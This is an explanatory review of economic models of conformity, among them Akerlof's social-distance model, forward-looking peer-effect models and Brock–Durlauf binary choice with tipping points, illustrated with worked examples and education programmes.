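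This result holds even when people's preferences differ somewhat. In simulations with 500 people, Smaldino and Epstein drew each person's preferred distance at random, so some wanted to be above the average and others below it. The group usually converged when the standard deviation of these preferences was below about one, but people moved ever further apart when it was higher.

The result depends heavily on measuring distance from the average in standard deviations. Once everyone does the same thing, the standard deviation is zero, so even someone who wants to stand out is satisfied with being identical to everyone else. When Smaldino and Epstein added a small fixed distance that people always want to keep from the average, groups with varied tastes stayed diverse. Groups with identical tastes still bunched together, but they kept moving as a group in one direction.

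### Closeness as a condition for keeping a group together

People may also stay close because their group would otherwise break up. *Holding a Group Together* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2021) describes a political party whose members care only about the position they express, and which splits if those positions are too far apart. The members have no taste for conformity, but a social norm fixes a range of acceptable positions, and each member picks the one she likes best within it.

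In equilibrium, every member chooses her favourite position in the range, these positions are close enough to hold the party together, and no wider range would also hold it together. Richter and Rubinstein compare the range to prices in a market. Party members need to know the limits but not which positions the others will choose, just as shoppers need to know the prices but not what everyone else is buying.

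Suppose three party members have ideals of 1, 4 and 7, and the party survives if each member's choice is within 1 of the average choice. One equilibrium range runs from 3 to 5. The members choose 3, 4 and 5, and any wider range would cause a split. Another equilibrium range runs from 2 to 3.5, where the members choose 2, 3.5 and 3.5.

In a large party, this would lead moderates to say exactly what they think and people with stronger views to cluster at the two limits. In Bernheim's model, by contrast, moderates cluster together and people with extreme ideals stand apart.

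Richter and Rubinstein also analyse the same party as an ordinary game, in which each member puts unity first and her own position second. They describe this as an extreme version of the trade-off in Jones's work. The game allows strange equilibria. For example, five members with ideals between 1 and 7 can end up with two at 99, one at 100 and two at 101. All of them would like to move back, but if any one moved alone, the average would shift and leave someone too far from it. With a shared range of acceptable positions, by contrast, the average always lies between the lowest and highest ideals.

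The weak point is that the model doesn't explain why anyone respects the limits. A member who steps outside the range suffers no penalty in the model, unlike a shopper who won't pay the price and so doesn't get the goods. Richter and Rubinstein suggest that the range tightens when a crisis threatens and relaxes when it is needlessly narrow, but they don't describe how members would make this happen.

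### Can a taste for conformity explain anything at all?

An economist can explain almost any habit by assuming a taste for conformity. The Amish, a Christian group that avoids much modern technology, travel by horse and buggy while people in the next town drive cars. A taste for doing what one's own group does would explain this difference, but it would explain it equally well if the Amish drove the cars. Postlewaite (1997), in *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences*, argues that the assumption of self-interest has predictive force only when economists also restrict what people can be interested in.

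Postlewaite (2010), in *Social Norms and Preferences*, wants economists to consider social motives and, where they can, derive them from more ordinary ones. He distinguishes deep preferences, which concern what a person enjoys for its own sake, from reduced-form preferences, which also reflect how other people will respond. For example, he would rather stay at home and watch television, but he goes to work because his employer pays him only if he does.

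Postlewaite's main example concerns wealth. Suppose that people care only about their own consumption and their children's, but that richer men marry richer women. Parents then save more to move their son ahead of his rivals, as if they cared about rank. If inheritances are spread evenly over a range of $100,000, an extra $1,000 moves a son past 1% of his rivals. Over a range of $50,000 it moves him past 2%, so parents have more reason to save where wealth is less spread out. If marriage depends on inherited rank instead of wealth, this reason to save disappears. The prediction about the spread of wealth isn't robust, however, and Postlewaite cites a related model in which greater inequality can strengthen competition for rank.

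Bernheim's model of conformity does much of what Postlewaite asks. It predicts no bunching when esteem matters little and a gap beside the norm when it matters more. But the model assumes that people want esteem, and Patel and Cartwright acknowledge that signalling models don't explain why reputation matters. Akerlof's later derivation starts instead from what people gain from dealing with others who are close to them.

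Some of the taste for conformity may be deeply ingrained. Postlewaite writes that he wouldn't take a pen from an absent colleague's desk even if he were certain to get away with it, because his upbringing would make him feel bad. Bisin and Verdier (1998) model how such preferences pass from one generation to the next and when a taste for status or conformity can last. In *Understanding conformity*, Bernheim and Exley compare theories in which tastes are fixed and only beliefs matter with theories in which the group changes people's tastes. Their laboratory results suggest that economists have focused too narrowly on beliefs.

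The difference matters to anyone who wants to change behaviour. Suppose lawyers keep the same long hours because their firm judges commitment by who is still at the office. If the firm finds a better measure, their apparent taste for conformity should fade. But lawyers who stay because they would feel guilty about leaving before their colleagues will keep working late.

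## How can the wish to stay close keep social groups apart?

People exchange favours, advice and company mostly with others who live much as they do. In the last of his three models, Akerlof derives the wish to be close from what people gain through these exchanges, and uses it to explain how a society can divide into groups that keep different habits for generations. His main example is education. Someone who stays at school much longer than her friends may earn more, but she may also lose them.

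### What people gain from each other

Each person starts from an inherited position on some scale, such as the amount of education that is usual in her family, and chooses a new position x. From each other person she expects to gain

e / [(f + inherited distance)(g + new distance)]

where e sets how valuable exchange is. Inherited distance is the gap between the positions the two people started from. New distance is the gap between the position she chooses and the one she expects the other person to hold. The constants f and g keep the gain from becoming infinite when two people are in the same place. Her utility is the sum of these gains over everyone else, plus the familiar private utility −ax² + bx + c, which peaks at b/2a.

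The person in the model doesn't value conformity for its own sake, but she gets less from other people when she moves away from them. The formula also fits people who stay close out of fear. Akerlof points out that subtracting a fixed amount for the jealousy and envy of friends and relatives would lower everyone's utility without changing anyone's choice.

The formula adapts one that economists borrowed from Newton's law of gravity to describe trade between countries. Trade rises with the size of the two economies and falls with the square of the distance between them. If f and g were zero and the two kinds of distance were equal, social exchange would follow the same inverse-square rule. Akerlof splits the squared distance into two separate distances so that where people come from still matters after they have moved.

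The analogy with gravity does not extend to how people move. Bodies at rest accelerate towards each other, and Akerlof writes that people who obeyed the same law of motion would all end up together at b/2a. In his model, people instead choose a new position each period, and each expects the others to stay where they are now (static expectations). People who choose this way can remain in separate clusters.

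### Three people and two classes

Akerlof illustrates this with three people. Two start close together and well below b/2a, the position where private utility peaks, and the third starts near it. He proves the result in general terms, and the numbers here are only an example. If e = 10, f = g = 1, a = 0.05, b = 1 and c = 0, everyone's private utility peaks at 10. Kim inherits position 1, Lee 1.2 and Mia 10.

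| Kim's new position | Gain from Lee | Gain from Mia | Private utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.94 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 7.99 |
| 1.2 | 8.33 | 0.10 | 1.13 | 9.56 |
| 6 | 1.44 | 0.20 | 4.20 | 5.84 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 6.85 |
| 10, if Lee is there too | 8.33 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 14.33 |

Kim expects Lee to stay at 1.2, so she moves to 1.2 too. Just below 1.2, more education brings her closer to Lee and raises her gain from Lee at a rate of about 8.3 per unit. Just above 1.2, more education lowers that gain at the same rate, which outweighs the private value of education, less than 0.9 per unit. Akerlof's proof depends on this sudden change, which resembles the change at the average under an absolute conformity loss.

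The pull toward Lee weakens as Kim moves further away, because she has little left to lose. Her loss from distance is therefore concave, and going halfway is worse for her than either staying with Lee or leaving altogether.

Lee reasons the same way and moves to 1. Mia chooses about 9.8. She gains only about 0.2 from Kim and Lee together, so she has little reason to give up private utility for them.

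Kim and Lee have swapped places. Each meant to join the other, but they are as far apart as before, and Kim's utility is about 8.2 instead of the 9.6 she expected. If they inherit these new positions in the next period, they swap back, and they keep swapping while Mia stays near 9.8. Akerlof calls this class stability. All three have the same ideal, and only their starting points keep them apart.

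Kim's choice depends heavily on inherited distance. Because she and Mia started so far apart, Kim would gain only 1 from Mia by moving to exactly where Mia is, whereas she would gain 8.33 from Lee by moving to exactly where Lee is. If inherited distance made no difference, Kim would get 16.0 by moving to 10 and 12.1 by joining Lee, so she would leave.

A larger reward for education may not be enough to make Kim leave. Private utility would have to be about 1.7 times as large before she left on her own, and about 3.6 times as large if she had two friends at Lee's position instead of one. Akerlof uses the same reasoning to explain why students from families with little education often leave school early even when generous scholarships are available.

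If all three were at 10, each would be better off, including Mia, whose utility would rise from 5.2 to 7.0. They would stay there, since nobody would gain by moving alone. So they could reach the best outcome if they all expected each other to choose it. But correct expectations don't guarantee that outcome. If Kim and Lee each expect the other to be at 1.2, both will choose 1.2 and both will be right. Akerlof likewise notes that a low position can survive under rational expectations, in which people correctly foresee what the others will do.

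### Corner boys, sisters and dialects

Akerlof supports the model with accounts of people's lives, mostly from poor American neighbourhoods. He prefers these to statistics because neighbours may behave alike for many reasons besides influencing each other, and he thinks a detailed account can reveal a person's motives.

The closest match to Kim is Doc in *Street Corner Society*, William Whyte's study of the Italian North End of Boston in the late 1930s. Whyte compared "college boys", who were moving up in the world, with "corner boys", who spent much of their time in the street. Doc led the corner boys. Whyte thought he was clever enough to have found school easy, and concluded that he had stayed behind out of loyalty. When people asked Doc why he hung around with the others, he would answer, "Why not? They're my friends."

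Akerlof admits that this doesn't quite fit the model. Kim and Lee hold each other back, and both would choose 10 if neither had the other to consider. But among the corner boys, only Doc seems to have wanted to be somewhere else. Akerlof suggests a fix in which one of the pair in each generation would move up if it were not for the other. The corner boys were also in the street because there were few jobs during the Depression.

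Lee Rainwater's *Behind Ghetto Walls* describes residents of Pruitt-Igoe, a housing project in St. Louis, in the late 1960s. A 15-year-old girl hoped to become a secretary and move away. She became pregnant while still young, and Akerlof argues that keeping to her plan would have cut her off from friends whose lives centred on boyfriends and babies. A young father compares the project to a jungle where the few good people must go along with the many bad ones. But he had also lost his job and his wife within the year, which could explain much of his despair without any wish to conform. Rainwater himself traced the residents' behaviour to conditions that white society had created.

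Carol Stack's *All Our Kin* supports the formula better, because she recorded the exchanges themselves. The poor Black families she studied near Chicago shared furniture, cars, meals and the care of each other's children. One woman, Ann, had become middle class, while her two sisters had not. Ann's daughter paid her cousin Georgia ten dollars a day to look after her child, and told Georgia not to shout at or spank the child. Georgia took offence. Later, when Ann tried to stop one of Georgia's daughters from chasing another child with a red-hot poker, Georgia told her not to interfere. These relatives were becoming less able to help each other as their ways of life diverged.

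Akerlof also looks at people who did leave. Claude Brown, who grew up in Harlem, found that he had to move away from his family and friends to get through school. Eddie Perry went from Harlem to an elite boarding school and, by his mentor's account, faced ridicule at home for "turning white". He was also uncomfortable at the school. In the model, someone who has moved halfway is in the same position, too far from old friends to benefit much from them and too far from anyone else to replace them.

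Akerlof says that such stories "do not statistically prove" that people try to conform to their friends and relatives. He regards them as reminders of something most people already know. He also chose them to illustrate his theory, so they can show that some people feel a pull to conform, but they give little evidence of how common or strong it is.

Dialects offer another kind of evidence. The linguist William Labov and his colleagues found that the speech of Black Americans in different cities was becoming more alike while moving away from standard American English. Akerlof argues that lasting dialects can arise only if people interact mainly within their own group. That seems right, but children pick up the speech they hear whether or not they want to fit in, so a dialect is better evidence of who talks to whom than of a wish to stay close.

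### Can a whole group move together?

If people stay where they are because they expect their friends to stay, a programme that moves the whole group at once might succeed where helping one person fails. Akerlof gives two examples.

In 1981 the businessman Eugene Lang promised a class of sixth graders in Harlem that he would pay for college if they finished high school. Six years later, Akerlof reports, 40 of the 51 who were still in the New York area seemed likely to go. He doubts that the money was decisive, since all of them could easily have found scholarships or loans elsewhere. He thinks the students now expected to lose touch with their classmates if they dropped out, whereas before they might have lost touch by working hard. People in the neighbourhood also saw the offer as luck, so students who accepted it did not seem to be rejecting their friends.

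The later results were good, though below that forecast. In April 1992, Sommerfeld's *Asked To 'Dream,' Students Beat the Odds* reported that 45 of the 54 students still in contact had a high-school diploma or its equivalent. Thirty-two had entered college, and two of them had bachelor's degrees. School officials had expected 60 to 75% of the class to drop out.

Akerlof mentions the obvious rival explanation, that Lang did much more than make a promise. He arranged tutoring, met students at his office on Saturdays and hired a youth worker to support them. Coons and Petrick, who ran a similar programme in Delaware, wrote in *A Decade of Making Dreams into Reality* (1992) that the personal attention makes the real difference, rather than the tuition money. Mentors who work full time with a class have a clear reason to think so, but their account also fits a practical difficulty with Akerlof's.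 According to Sommerfeld, the students in one of these programmes might be spread over as many as 15 high schools by ninth or tenth grade, so most of the people they saw each day would have had no such promise.

Lang's promise grew into a national programme called I Have A Dream, whose foundation now advertises that its students are three times as likely to earn a bachelor's degree. But the US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse, in *I Have A Dream* (2009), found 14 studies of the programme, none of which met its standards, and drew no conclusion about whether the programme works. Several of the studies had not shown that the students and the comparison group were alike at the start.

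A randomized trial in Milwaukee came closer to testing the promise without the mentors. Harris and Mills (2024), in *Should College Be "Free"?*, chose 18 of 36 high schools at random, and in 2011 every first-time ninth grader in those schools received an offer of $12,000 for college. The offer raised students' expectations of going to college, but it did not improve their attendance or grades or increase the share who entered college. In the published version, Harris and Mills (2025) say only that the offer may have increased graduation from two-year colleges.

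This counts against the idea that a public promise to a whole year group is enough. But it is not a clean test of Akerlof's model, because the offer had conditions on grades and attendance that only 16% of an earlier class had met. A student might well have raised her own hopes while expecting most of her friends not to qualify. Harris and Mills also suspect that the offer influenced other students and teachers less than a full-scale programme would, because it was temporary and went to only one year group.

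Akerlof's second example is the work of James Comer, a child psychiatrist at Yale, in two schools in New Haven. Comer found students, parents and staff angry with each other, and he taught them to look for the cause of a problem before reacting. In one of his stories, a new boy raised his fists after someone stepped on his foot. Another child told him, "we don't do that here", and the new boy lowered his fists. Akerlof's interpretation is that anger, which had once helped children gain acceptance, now threatened it.

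The Los Angeles Times, in *Parent-School Relationship Crucial, He Says*, reported that fourth graders at one of the schools had been 19 months behind the national average in reading and 18 months behind in mathematics. By Comer's account, fourth graders there were later a year ahead. These figures come from the programme's founder and cover one school over about twenty years, during which many other things could have changed. However, a review described by Education Week (2002) placed Comer's programme among the three school reforms with the strongest evidence.

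Two large trials found more modest results. *Comer's School Development Program in Chicago* (Cook, Murphy and Hunt, 2000) compared ten schools that used the programme with nine that did not. By the last two years of the study, the Comer schools had gained about 3 percentile points more in reading and mathematics. Their students also reported less misbehaviour, better control of their anger and stronger disapproval of breaking rules. *Comer's School Development Program in Prince George's County, Maryland* (Cook and colleagues, 1999), a randomized trial of 23 middle schools, found that students in Comer schools changed no more than students in the other schools. The researchers attributed this to schools having carried out only part of the programme.

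Experts have disagreed about the same evidence. In the US Department of Justice profile *Comer's School Development Program*, CrimeSolutions rated the programme as having no effects in 2015, but changed the rating to "promising" in 2021 after reviewing the Chicago study again with a new scoring method.

The Chicago results fit Akerlof's explanation fairly well, because students' views about misbehaviour changed along with their conduct. But the programme also changed how adults ran the schools, and calmer, better-organized teachers could have produced both changes even if no student cared what the others thought. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know what each student believed her classmates would accept.

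Akerlof concludes that reformers should choose a group small enough to contain most of the relationships that matter to its members. A city neighbourhood may look like a community to an outsider but be too large, while a school may be about the right size. The failure in Maryland suggests that even a school can be hard to change as a whole.

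## What changes when people look ahead to the group's future choices?

Kim and Lee swapped places because each expected the other to stay put. People who know each other well can usually predict better than that, and they may foresee what their colleagues will do next month, not just today. The more distant future matters only if today's choice affects later ones. If a worker could change her hours every month without trouble, she would need to foresee only this month's average.

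Suppose instead that changing hours is unpleasant in itself. Everyone in an office worked eight hours a day last month, and eight is also everyone's ideal this month. They all know that a large order will raise the ideal to twelve next month, after which the office will close.

| What the workers take into account | Hours this month | Hours next month |
|---|---|---|
| Their colleagues' hours last month | 8.00 | 8.80 |
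| Their colleagues' expected hours this month | 8.00 | 10.00 |
| What everyone will do this month and next | 8.77 | 10.38 |

Workers who try to match last month's average hardly respond when the order arrives. Those who try to match the current average respond more, because each knows that the others are about to work longer too. A month before the order arrives, those who look ahead already start working 46 minutes longer, so that they have less to change later.

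### Habits, ideals and neighbours

The last row comes from the model in *Dynamic Linear Economies with Social Interactions*, a 2018 paper by Onur Özgür, Alberto Bisin and Yann Bramoullé. People stand in a line or a circle, and each has two neighbours. If x is a person's choice, her loss of utility in one period is

α₁(x − her last choice)² + α₂(x − her current ideal)² + α₃(x − one neighbour's choice)² + α₃(x − the other neighbour's choice)²

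The weight α₁ reflects habit, or the trouble of changing, α₂ reflects her attachment to her current ideal, and α₃ reflects her taste for conformity. She wants to minimize the total of her present and expected future losses, with each period counting β times as much as the one before. The table above uses α₁ = α₂ = 0.2, α₃ = 0.3 and β = 0.95.

The model makes the strong assumption that everyone can see all past choices and everyone's current ideal. In *Conformity Concerns*, Orzach (2024) instead has people learn about their peers' preferences by watching them, and finds that a growing wish to conform can stop this learning too early.

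### How much weight the future gets

The easiest way to find the weights is to start with the last period and assume that everyone is alike. Neighbours then make the same choice, so the conformity loss is zero and a small move away from them adds practically nothing to it. If p is last month's hours and q is the current ideal, a worker's best choice satisfies

α₁(p − x) + α₂(q − x) = 0

She therefore puts a weight of C₁ = α₁/(α₁ + α₂) on the past and the rest on her ideal.

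One month earlier, she also has to consider next month's hours, x′. Working longer now makes it easier to work long hours then:

α₁(p − x) + α₂(q − x) + βα₁(x′ − x) = 0

She doesn't need a separate term for how today's hours will change her own choice next month. That choice will be her best one, so a slight change in it barely affects her utility. She can also leave out her influence on her neighbours' later hours for a similar reason, as long as everyone stays alike.

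She knows from the last-period formula that x′ will be C₁x + (1 − C₁)q′, where q′ is next month's ideal. Substituting this and solving for x gives the weights with two months left. The same steps work for any number of months. With l months left, counting the current one, the weight on past choices is

C_l = α₁ / [α₁ + α₂ + α₁β(1 − C_{l−1})]

The weights on current ideals, D_l, and on expected future ideals, E_l, have the same denominator:

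D_l = α₂ / [α₁ + α₂ + α₁β(1 − C_{l−1})]

E_l = α₁β(1 − C_{l−1}) / [α₁ + α₂ + α₁β(1 − C_{l−1})]

The three weights always add up to one. (A footnote in the 2018 paper prints different denominators for D_l and E_l, which are correct only if α₁ = α₂. With α₁ at 0.3 and α₂ at 0.1, they would make the weights with two months left add up to 1.15. The paper's appendix has the correct ones.)

| Months left | Weight on past choices | Weight on current ideals | Weight on expected future ideals |
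|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.404 | 0.404 | 0.192 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.221 |
| Very many | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.225 |

Most of the change happens in the last two months, so people with three months left behave almost as if they had unlimited time. If α₁ is zero, the weight on the future is zero too, however patient people are.

Looking ahead also makes people respond more to a lasting change than to a temporary one. Far from the end, if everyone's ideal rises by an hour for one month, they all work 23 minutes longer that month. If they expect the rise to last, they work 37 minutes longer from the start. A short trial of a new incentive could therefore make it look weaker than it would be as a permanent policy.

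### Whose past and whose ideals count

The taste for conformity, α₃, doesn't appear in any of these formulas. It determines whose past choices and ideals a person responds to, but not how much weight the past, present and future receive in total.

In the last month of the example, a worker puts a weight of 0.25 on her own past hours, 0.083 on those of each neighbour, 0.028 on those of each neighbour's other neighbour, and so on, with each weight a third of the one before. The weights add up to 0.5. If α₃ is 0.1 and the other two weights are 0.4 each, the total is still 0.5, but the weight on her own past hours rises to 0.41.

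An extra hour of work today therefore has small effects on other people later. In the example, it leads each neighbour to work five minutes longer in the last month, and a forward-looking worker takes this into account too.

With two months left, the weight on her own past is 0.212 and the weight on each neighbour's is 0.065. Her own past makes up 52% of the total weight on past choices, compared with 50% in the last month. Simulations in *Dynamic Linear Economies with Social Interactions* also show that people give relatively more weight to their own history when more time remains. Someone who looks ahead is also trying to stay close to her own future choices, which reduces her neighbours' influence. This motive weakens as the end approaches, so she conforms more.

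### Why a last period leaves only one equilibrium

Suppose there were two equilibria in the last month, and that the person whose hours differed most between them worked an hour longer in one than in the other. Her neighbours' hours would differ by at most an hour. Since those hours have a combined weight of 0.6 in her best reply, her own hours could differ by no more than 36 minutes, which contradicts the assumption. So there can be only one equilibrium in the last month.

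With two months left, everyone can work out what the last month's equilibrium will be for any hours they choose now. The same kind of argument then shows that the current month has only one equilibrium, and so does each earlier month. This holds however strong the taste for conformity is, as long as people also care about their own past or ideal hours. If they cared about neither, everyone working the same hours would be an equilibrium, whatever the number of hours.

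The argument starts from the last period, so it can't be used when there isn't one. As the last period moves further into the future, the single equilibrium converges to a limit that is also an equilibrium of the endless model. But the endless model may have other equilibria, so economists who use the limit are choosing one of possibly several.

In that equilibrium, the effect of a group's starting point fades over time. If two otherwise identical offices start an hour apart, the gap falls to 23 minutes after one month, nine after two and less than four after three. By contrast, in Akerlof's office with an absolute conformity loss, a temporary pay rise could change hours permanently.

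The difference comes from the quadratic loss, not from looking ahead. If Akerlof's workers look ahead but can change their hours freely, every average from eight to twelve hours is still an equilibrium in each month, even if they know when the office will close.

It was not obvious that these models have an equilibrium. With infinitely many people, a small change in one person's choice can affect everyone's later choices, and all of those can affect her in turn. In *Rational Expectations Equilibria of Economies with Local Interactions* (2004, journal version 2006), Bisin, Horst and Özgür found conditions for an equilibrium in a more general class of models. But their results for people who look ahead require influence to run in one direction. For example, each apprentice might watch the one who started before her, while nobody watches those who started later. An apprentice then never has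 to consider how her choice might affect her later through the person she watches. The 2018 paper allows influence in both directions but assumes quadratic losses.

### Telling conformity from similar tastes

If two friends both smoke, one may be copying the other, or they may have become friends because they like the same things. Following them over time is not enough to tell which. A model without conformity or habits fits any record of choices made by conformists with habits equally well, if each person's ideal happens to equal whatever she chose. *Dynamic Linear Economies with Social Interactions* uses this argument to prove that researchers cannot detect a taste for conformity from choices unless they also know something about how ideals change.

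The solution is to find what economists call an instrument, an observable outside influence that shifts a person's ideal. Suppose Ada's friend Ben has cigarettes at home, which makes him smoke more. If Ada then smokes more too, her response shows how strongly she follows him. Her own circumstances last year can similarly show how much her past smoking affects her now.

If Ada also takes cigarettes from Ben's house, his circumstances affect her directly. Researchers can then use the circumstances of Ben's other friends, who influence Ada only through him. The method fails if these circumstances are related to tastes that the researchers cannot see, and it could then find conformity where there is none.

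When there is a last period, this comparison is enough to measure habit and the taste for conformity. Nobody looks ahead in that period, so researchers need the earlier periods to measure how much people care about the future. With two periods left, a person's choice is also related to what she will do next only if she is forward-looking. When there is no last period, researchers must also assume that circumstances far enough in the past do not help to predict future ones.

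The weights that short-sighted people put on others' past choices also follow a distinctive pattern, in which each weight is the same fraction of the one before. The last month of the office example shows this pattern, with a fraction of 0.333. With two months left, forward-looking workers' first weight on others is 0.304 of the weight on their own past choice, and the next two weights are 0.320 and 0.335 of the one before. These differences are so small that it would take a lot of data to detect them.

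### What goes wrong if researchers ignore the future

A researcher who assumes that people are short-sighted will misread these weights. In the office example, past choices have a total weight of 0.404 with two months left. Someone who mistook this for the last month's weight would underestimate how much habit matters.

The theory does not determine whether ignoring the future makes the estimated taste for conformity too high or too low. In *Dynamic Linear Economies with Social Interactions*, Özgür and his co-authors simulated 2,001 forward-looking people 500 times and estimated their preferences with different methods. The method that ignored the future underestimated both habit and conformity, and so exaggerated people's attachment to their own ideals. The correct method recovered the true values, though it needed many more people to measure β well than to measure the other weights.

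*Dynamic Social Interactions and Health Risk Behavior* (Arduini, Bisin and colleagues, 2019) applies a version of the model to smoking and drinking among 1,207 American students in grades 10 to 12. The students had named their friends, and most of the data came from two surveys a year apart. The paper compares three models, all of which allow for the possibility that similar students become friends.

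| Model | Habits | Looking ahead | Fit to the data (pseudo-R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | No | No | 0.057 |
| Short-sighted | Yes | No | 0.249 |
| Forward-looking | Yes | Yes | 0.319 |

Friends influenced a student's choices about half as strongly as the student's own tastes in the static model, but more than twice as strongly in the forward-looking model. The short-sighted model gave similar preferences to the forward-looking one, so the error in measuring conformity seems to have come mostly from leaving out habits, and much less from leaving out future choices.

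The forward-looking model fitted better, and the weight students put on the future was clearly above zero. Arduini and colleagues tested the model by predicting the behaviour of younger students whose data they had not used to estimate it. The average predictions were close for every subgroup, though the model explained only about a fifth of the variation between individuals.

They also calculated a social multiplier, which compares the total effect of a change in everyone's tastes with its direct effect on each student. For a one-year change, it was 1.53 in grade 10, 1.56 in grade 11 and about 1.7 in grade 12. They interpret the rise as evidence that students expect to lose their high-school friends after graduation. However, the rise was calculated from the fitted model and not observed separately. The model also assumes that students look no further ahead than grade 12, though a student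 who expects to go on smoking at college has reason to do so.

A student responds by one unit if cigarettes become easier to get for her alone, and by 1.7 units if they become easier to get for everyone. The multiplier is 1.7 because conformity holds her back when her friends have not changed their behaviour, not because it strengthens her response to a common change. The same applies to the general pay rise in the office.

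The estimated effect of a permanent change in grade 10 grows from 1.55 in that grade to 3.68 in grade 12, but part of that growth comes from habits, which carry earlier changes forward. A 2025 version of the study, listed in Bisin's *All Publications*, covers only smoking and separates the direct effect of a permanent change from the social effect. In that version, the relative social effect is large in grade 10 and declines in the next two grades.

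### Saving for the years when friends will spend more

Looking ahead can matter even without habits if a person has a fixed amount to divide between periods. Suppose Ada has $100,000 to spend over two years and Ben has $60,000. Without a taste for conformity, each would spend half in each year, and the gap between them would be $20,000 a year. Ada could get closer to Ben by spending $5,000 less this year, but she would then have $5,000 more to spend next year. The gaps would be $15,000 and $25,000, which under a quadratic loss is worse than two gaps of $20,000. She therefore still spends half each year, however much she dislikes standing out.

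Now suppose Ben will earn most of his money next year and cannot borrow, so he spends $20,000 this year and $40,000 next year. If Ada gives her private utility and the conformity loss equal weight, and both are quadratic, she spends $45,000 this year and $55,000 next year. She saves because she expects Ben to spend more later. If she assumed he would keep spending what he spends now, she would have no reason to spend less this year than next.

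Michael Binder and Hashem Pesaran study such decisions in *Life-Cycle Consumption under Social Interactions* (2001). They consider altruism and jealousy as well as conformity, and combine them with habits and caution about uncertain income. These combinations may help explain why people's spending does not respond to income changes in the way simpler theories of saving predict.

### When history and expectations compete

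When a group could settle on more than one norm, people might guess which it will be from what others did before or from what others are likely to do next. In *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (2015), Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson study how these two influences compete. In their model, each person interacts with someone from the previous generation and someone from the next, and would like to cooperate if they do, but has only imperfect information about past behavior.

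A simplified example shows why the balance between the generations matters. Suppose a new partner in a firm will cooperate if the weighted chance that the others cooperate is at least one half. The partner before her did not cooperate. If her dealings with the next partner have a weight of 0.4, she won't cooperate even if she is certain that the next partner would. The next partner faces the same choice, so the bad norm continues. If the weight is 0.6, she will cooperate as long as she is confident enough that the next partner will too.

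Acemoglu and Jackson find that history determines the norm when people care mainly about the previous generation's choices. When they care more about the next generation's choices, cooperation tends to fall if it is high and recover if it is low.

They also show how a prominent person can overturn a norm of low cooperation. Suppose the weight on the next partner is 0.6, but there is only a 70% chance that the next partner will notice what the current partner did and follow her example. The weighted chance of cooperation is then 0.42, which is too low for the current partner to cooperate. If everyone who comes later can see what she does, and she can count on her successor to follow, it rises to 0.6 and she cooperates. But if the weight were 0.4, she would have no reason to cooperate first, even if everyone could see her do it.

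## What happens when the choice is yes or no?

Some decisions have only two options, such as finishing school or dropping out, or working a six-hour or a ten-hour shift. *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001) presents the standard model of such choices. With a quadratic conformity loss, this model can have three equilibria, whereas there is only one when people can choose any number of hours.

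### From one worker's choice to the office average

Let x be 1 if a worker takes the long shift and −1 if she takes the short one, and let m be the average she expects. If everyone takes the long shift, m is 1, and if the office is evenly split, m is 0. Her utility is

U(x) = hx + ε(x) − J(x − m)²/2

Here h is a private leaning all the workers share, and a positive h favours the long shift. Her own random taste for each shift is ε(x), which her colleagues cannot see. J is the taste for conformity, written θ in earlier sections.

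The conformity loss is J(1 − m)²/2 on the long shift and J(1 + m)²/2 on the short one. The long shift is therefore better for her by

2h + 2Jm + ε(1) − ε(−1)

Brock and Durlauf assume that the difference between the two random tastes follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose width depends on β. Half the workers have a personal preference worth less than about 1.1/β units of utility, so a high β means that most of them don't much mind which shift they work. The chance that a worker takes the long shift is then

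1 / (1 + e^(−2β(h + Jm)))

Subtracting the chance that she takes the short shift gives her expected choice, which is tanh(β(h + Jm)). The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Under rational expectations, the average that workers expect must be the one their choices produce:

m = tanh(β(h + Jm))

### How one equilibrium becomes three

When h is zero, the workers have no shared leaning. An evenly split office is then always an equilibrium, because nobody has a social reason to prefer either shift.

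To look for other averages that fulfil expectations, suppose the workers expect a small majority for the long shift, with average m. Near zero, tanh(y) is close to y, so the actual average is about βJm. If βJ is below 1, the majority is smaller than expected, and only an even split can fulfil expectations. If βJ is above 1, the majority is larger than expected. But the average cannot exceed 1, so the curve must flatten, and at some larger majority the actual average equals the expected one again. By symmetry, the same happens on the short-shift side.

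With βJ at 1.5, the three equilibria are averages of 0 and about ±0.86. At 0.86, 93% of the office works the long shift.

The even split is unstable. Suppose 55% of the workers happen to take the long shift one month, and everyone responds to the previous month's average. The share rises to 57%, then 61%, 66% and 72%, and continues towards 93%. If it had started at 45%, it would have fallen towards 7%, so a small chance difference at the start can determine which shift most workers end up taking.

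In *A Framework for the Study of Individual Behavior and Social Interactions*, Durlauf explains why β matters as much as J. When β is low, many people have tastes strong enough to override any social pressure. They split about equally between the two choices, which leaves too few others for most of the group to end up on one side. At the threshold βJ = 1, the penalty for standing alone against a unanimous office is about 1.8 times as strong as the median worker's own preference.

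The extra equilibria remain under a quadratic loss because the smallest possible move is from one shift to the other. For someone in a large majority, that switch brings nearly the full penalty, whereas workers with flexible hours could move away from the average a few minutes at a time.

### Tipping

When workers share a preference for one shift, an equilibrium in which most of them choose the other is harder to sustain. The table shows the share of workers on the long shift, with βJ held at 1.5.

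| Shared leaning βh | Share without any conformity | Short-shift equilibrium | Unstable equilibrium | Long-shift equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7% | 50% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 10% | 40% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 18% | 25% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 65% | None | None | 97% |

As βh rises, the short-shift and unstable equilibria move towards each other. They meet when βh is about 0.21 and then disappear, leaving only the long-shift equilibrium. Brock and Durlauf prove that such a threshold exists whenever βJ is above 1. The stronger the taste for conformity relative to private tastes, the larger the leaning needed to remove the extra equilibria.

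The unstable equilibrium is a tipping point. When βh is 0.1, an office with 35% of its workers on the long shift falls to 10%, while one with 45% rises to 95%. An employer could therefore make the long shift prevail by persuading enough people to try it for a while, without changing the pay. According to *Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (2007), Thomas Schelling brought this idea into social science in the 1970s, borrowing the term "critical mass" from physics.

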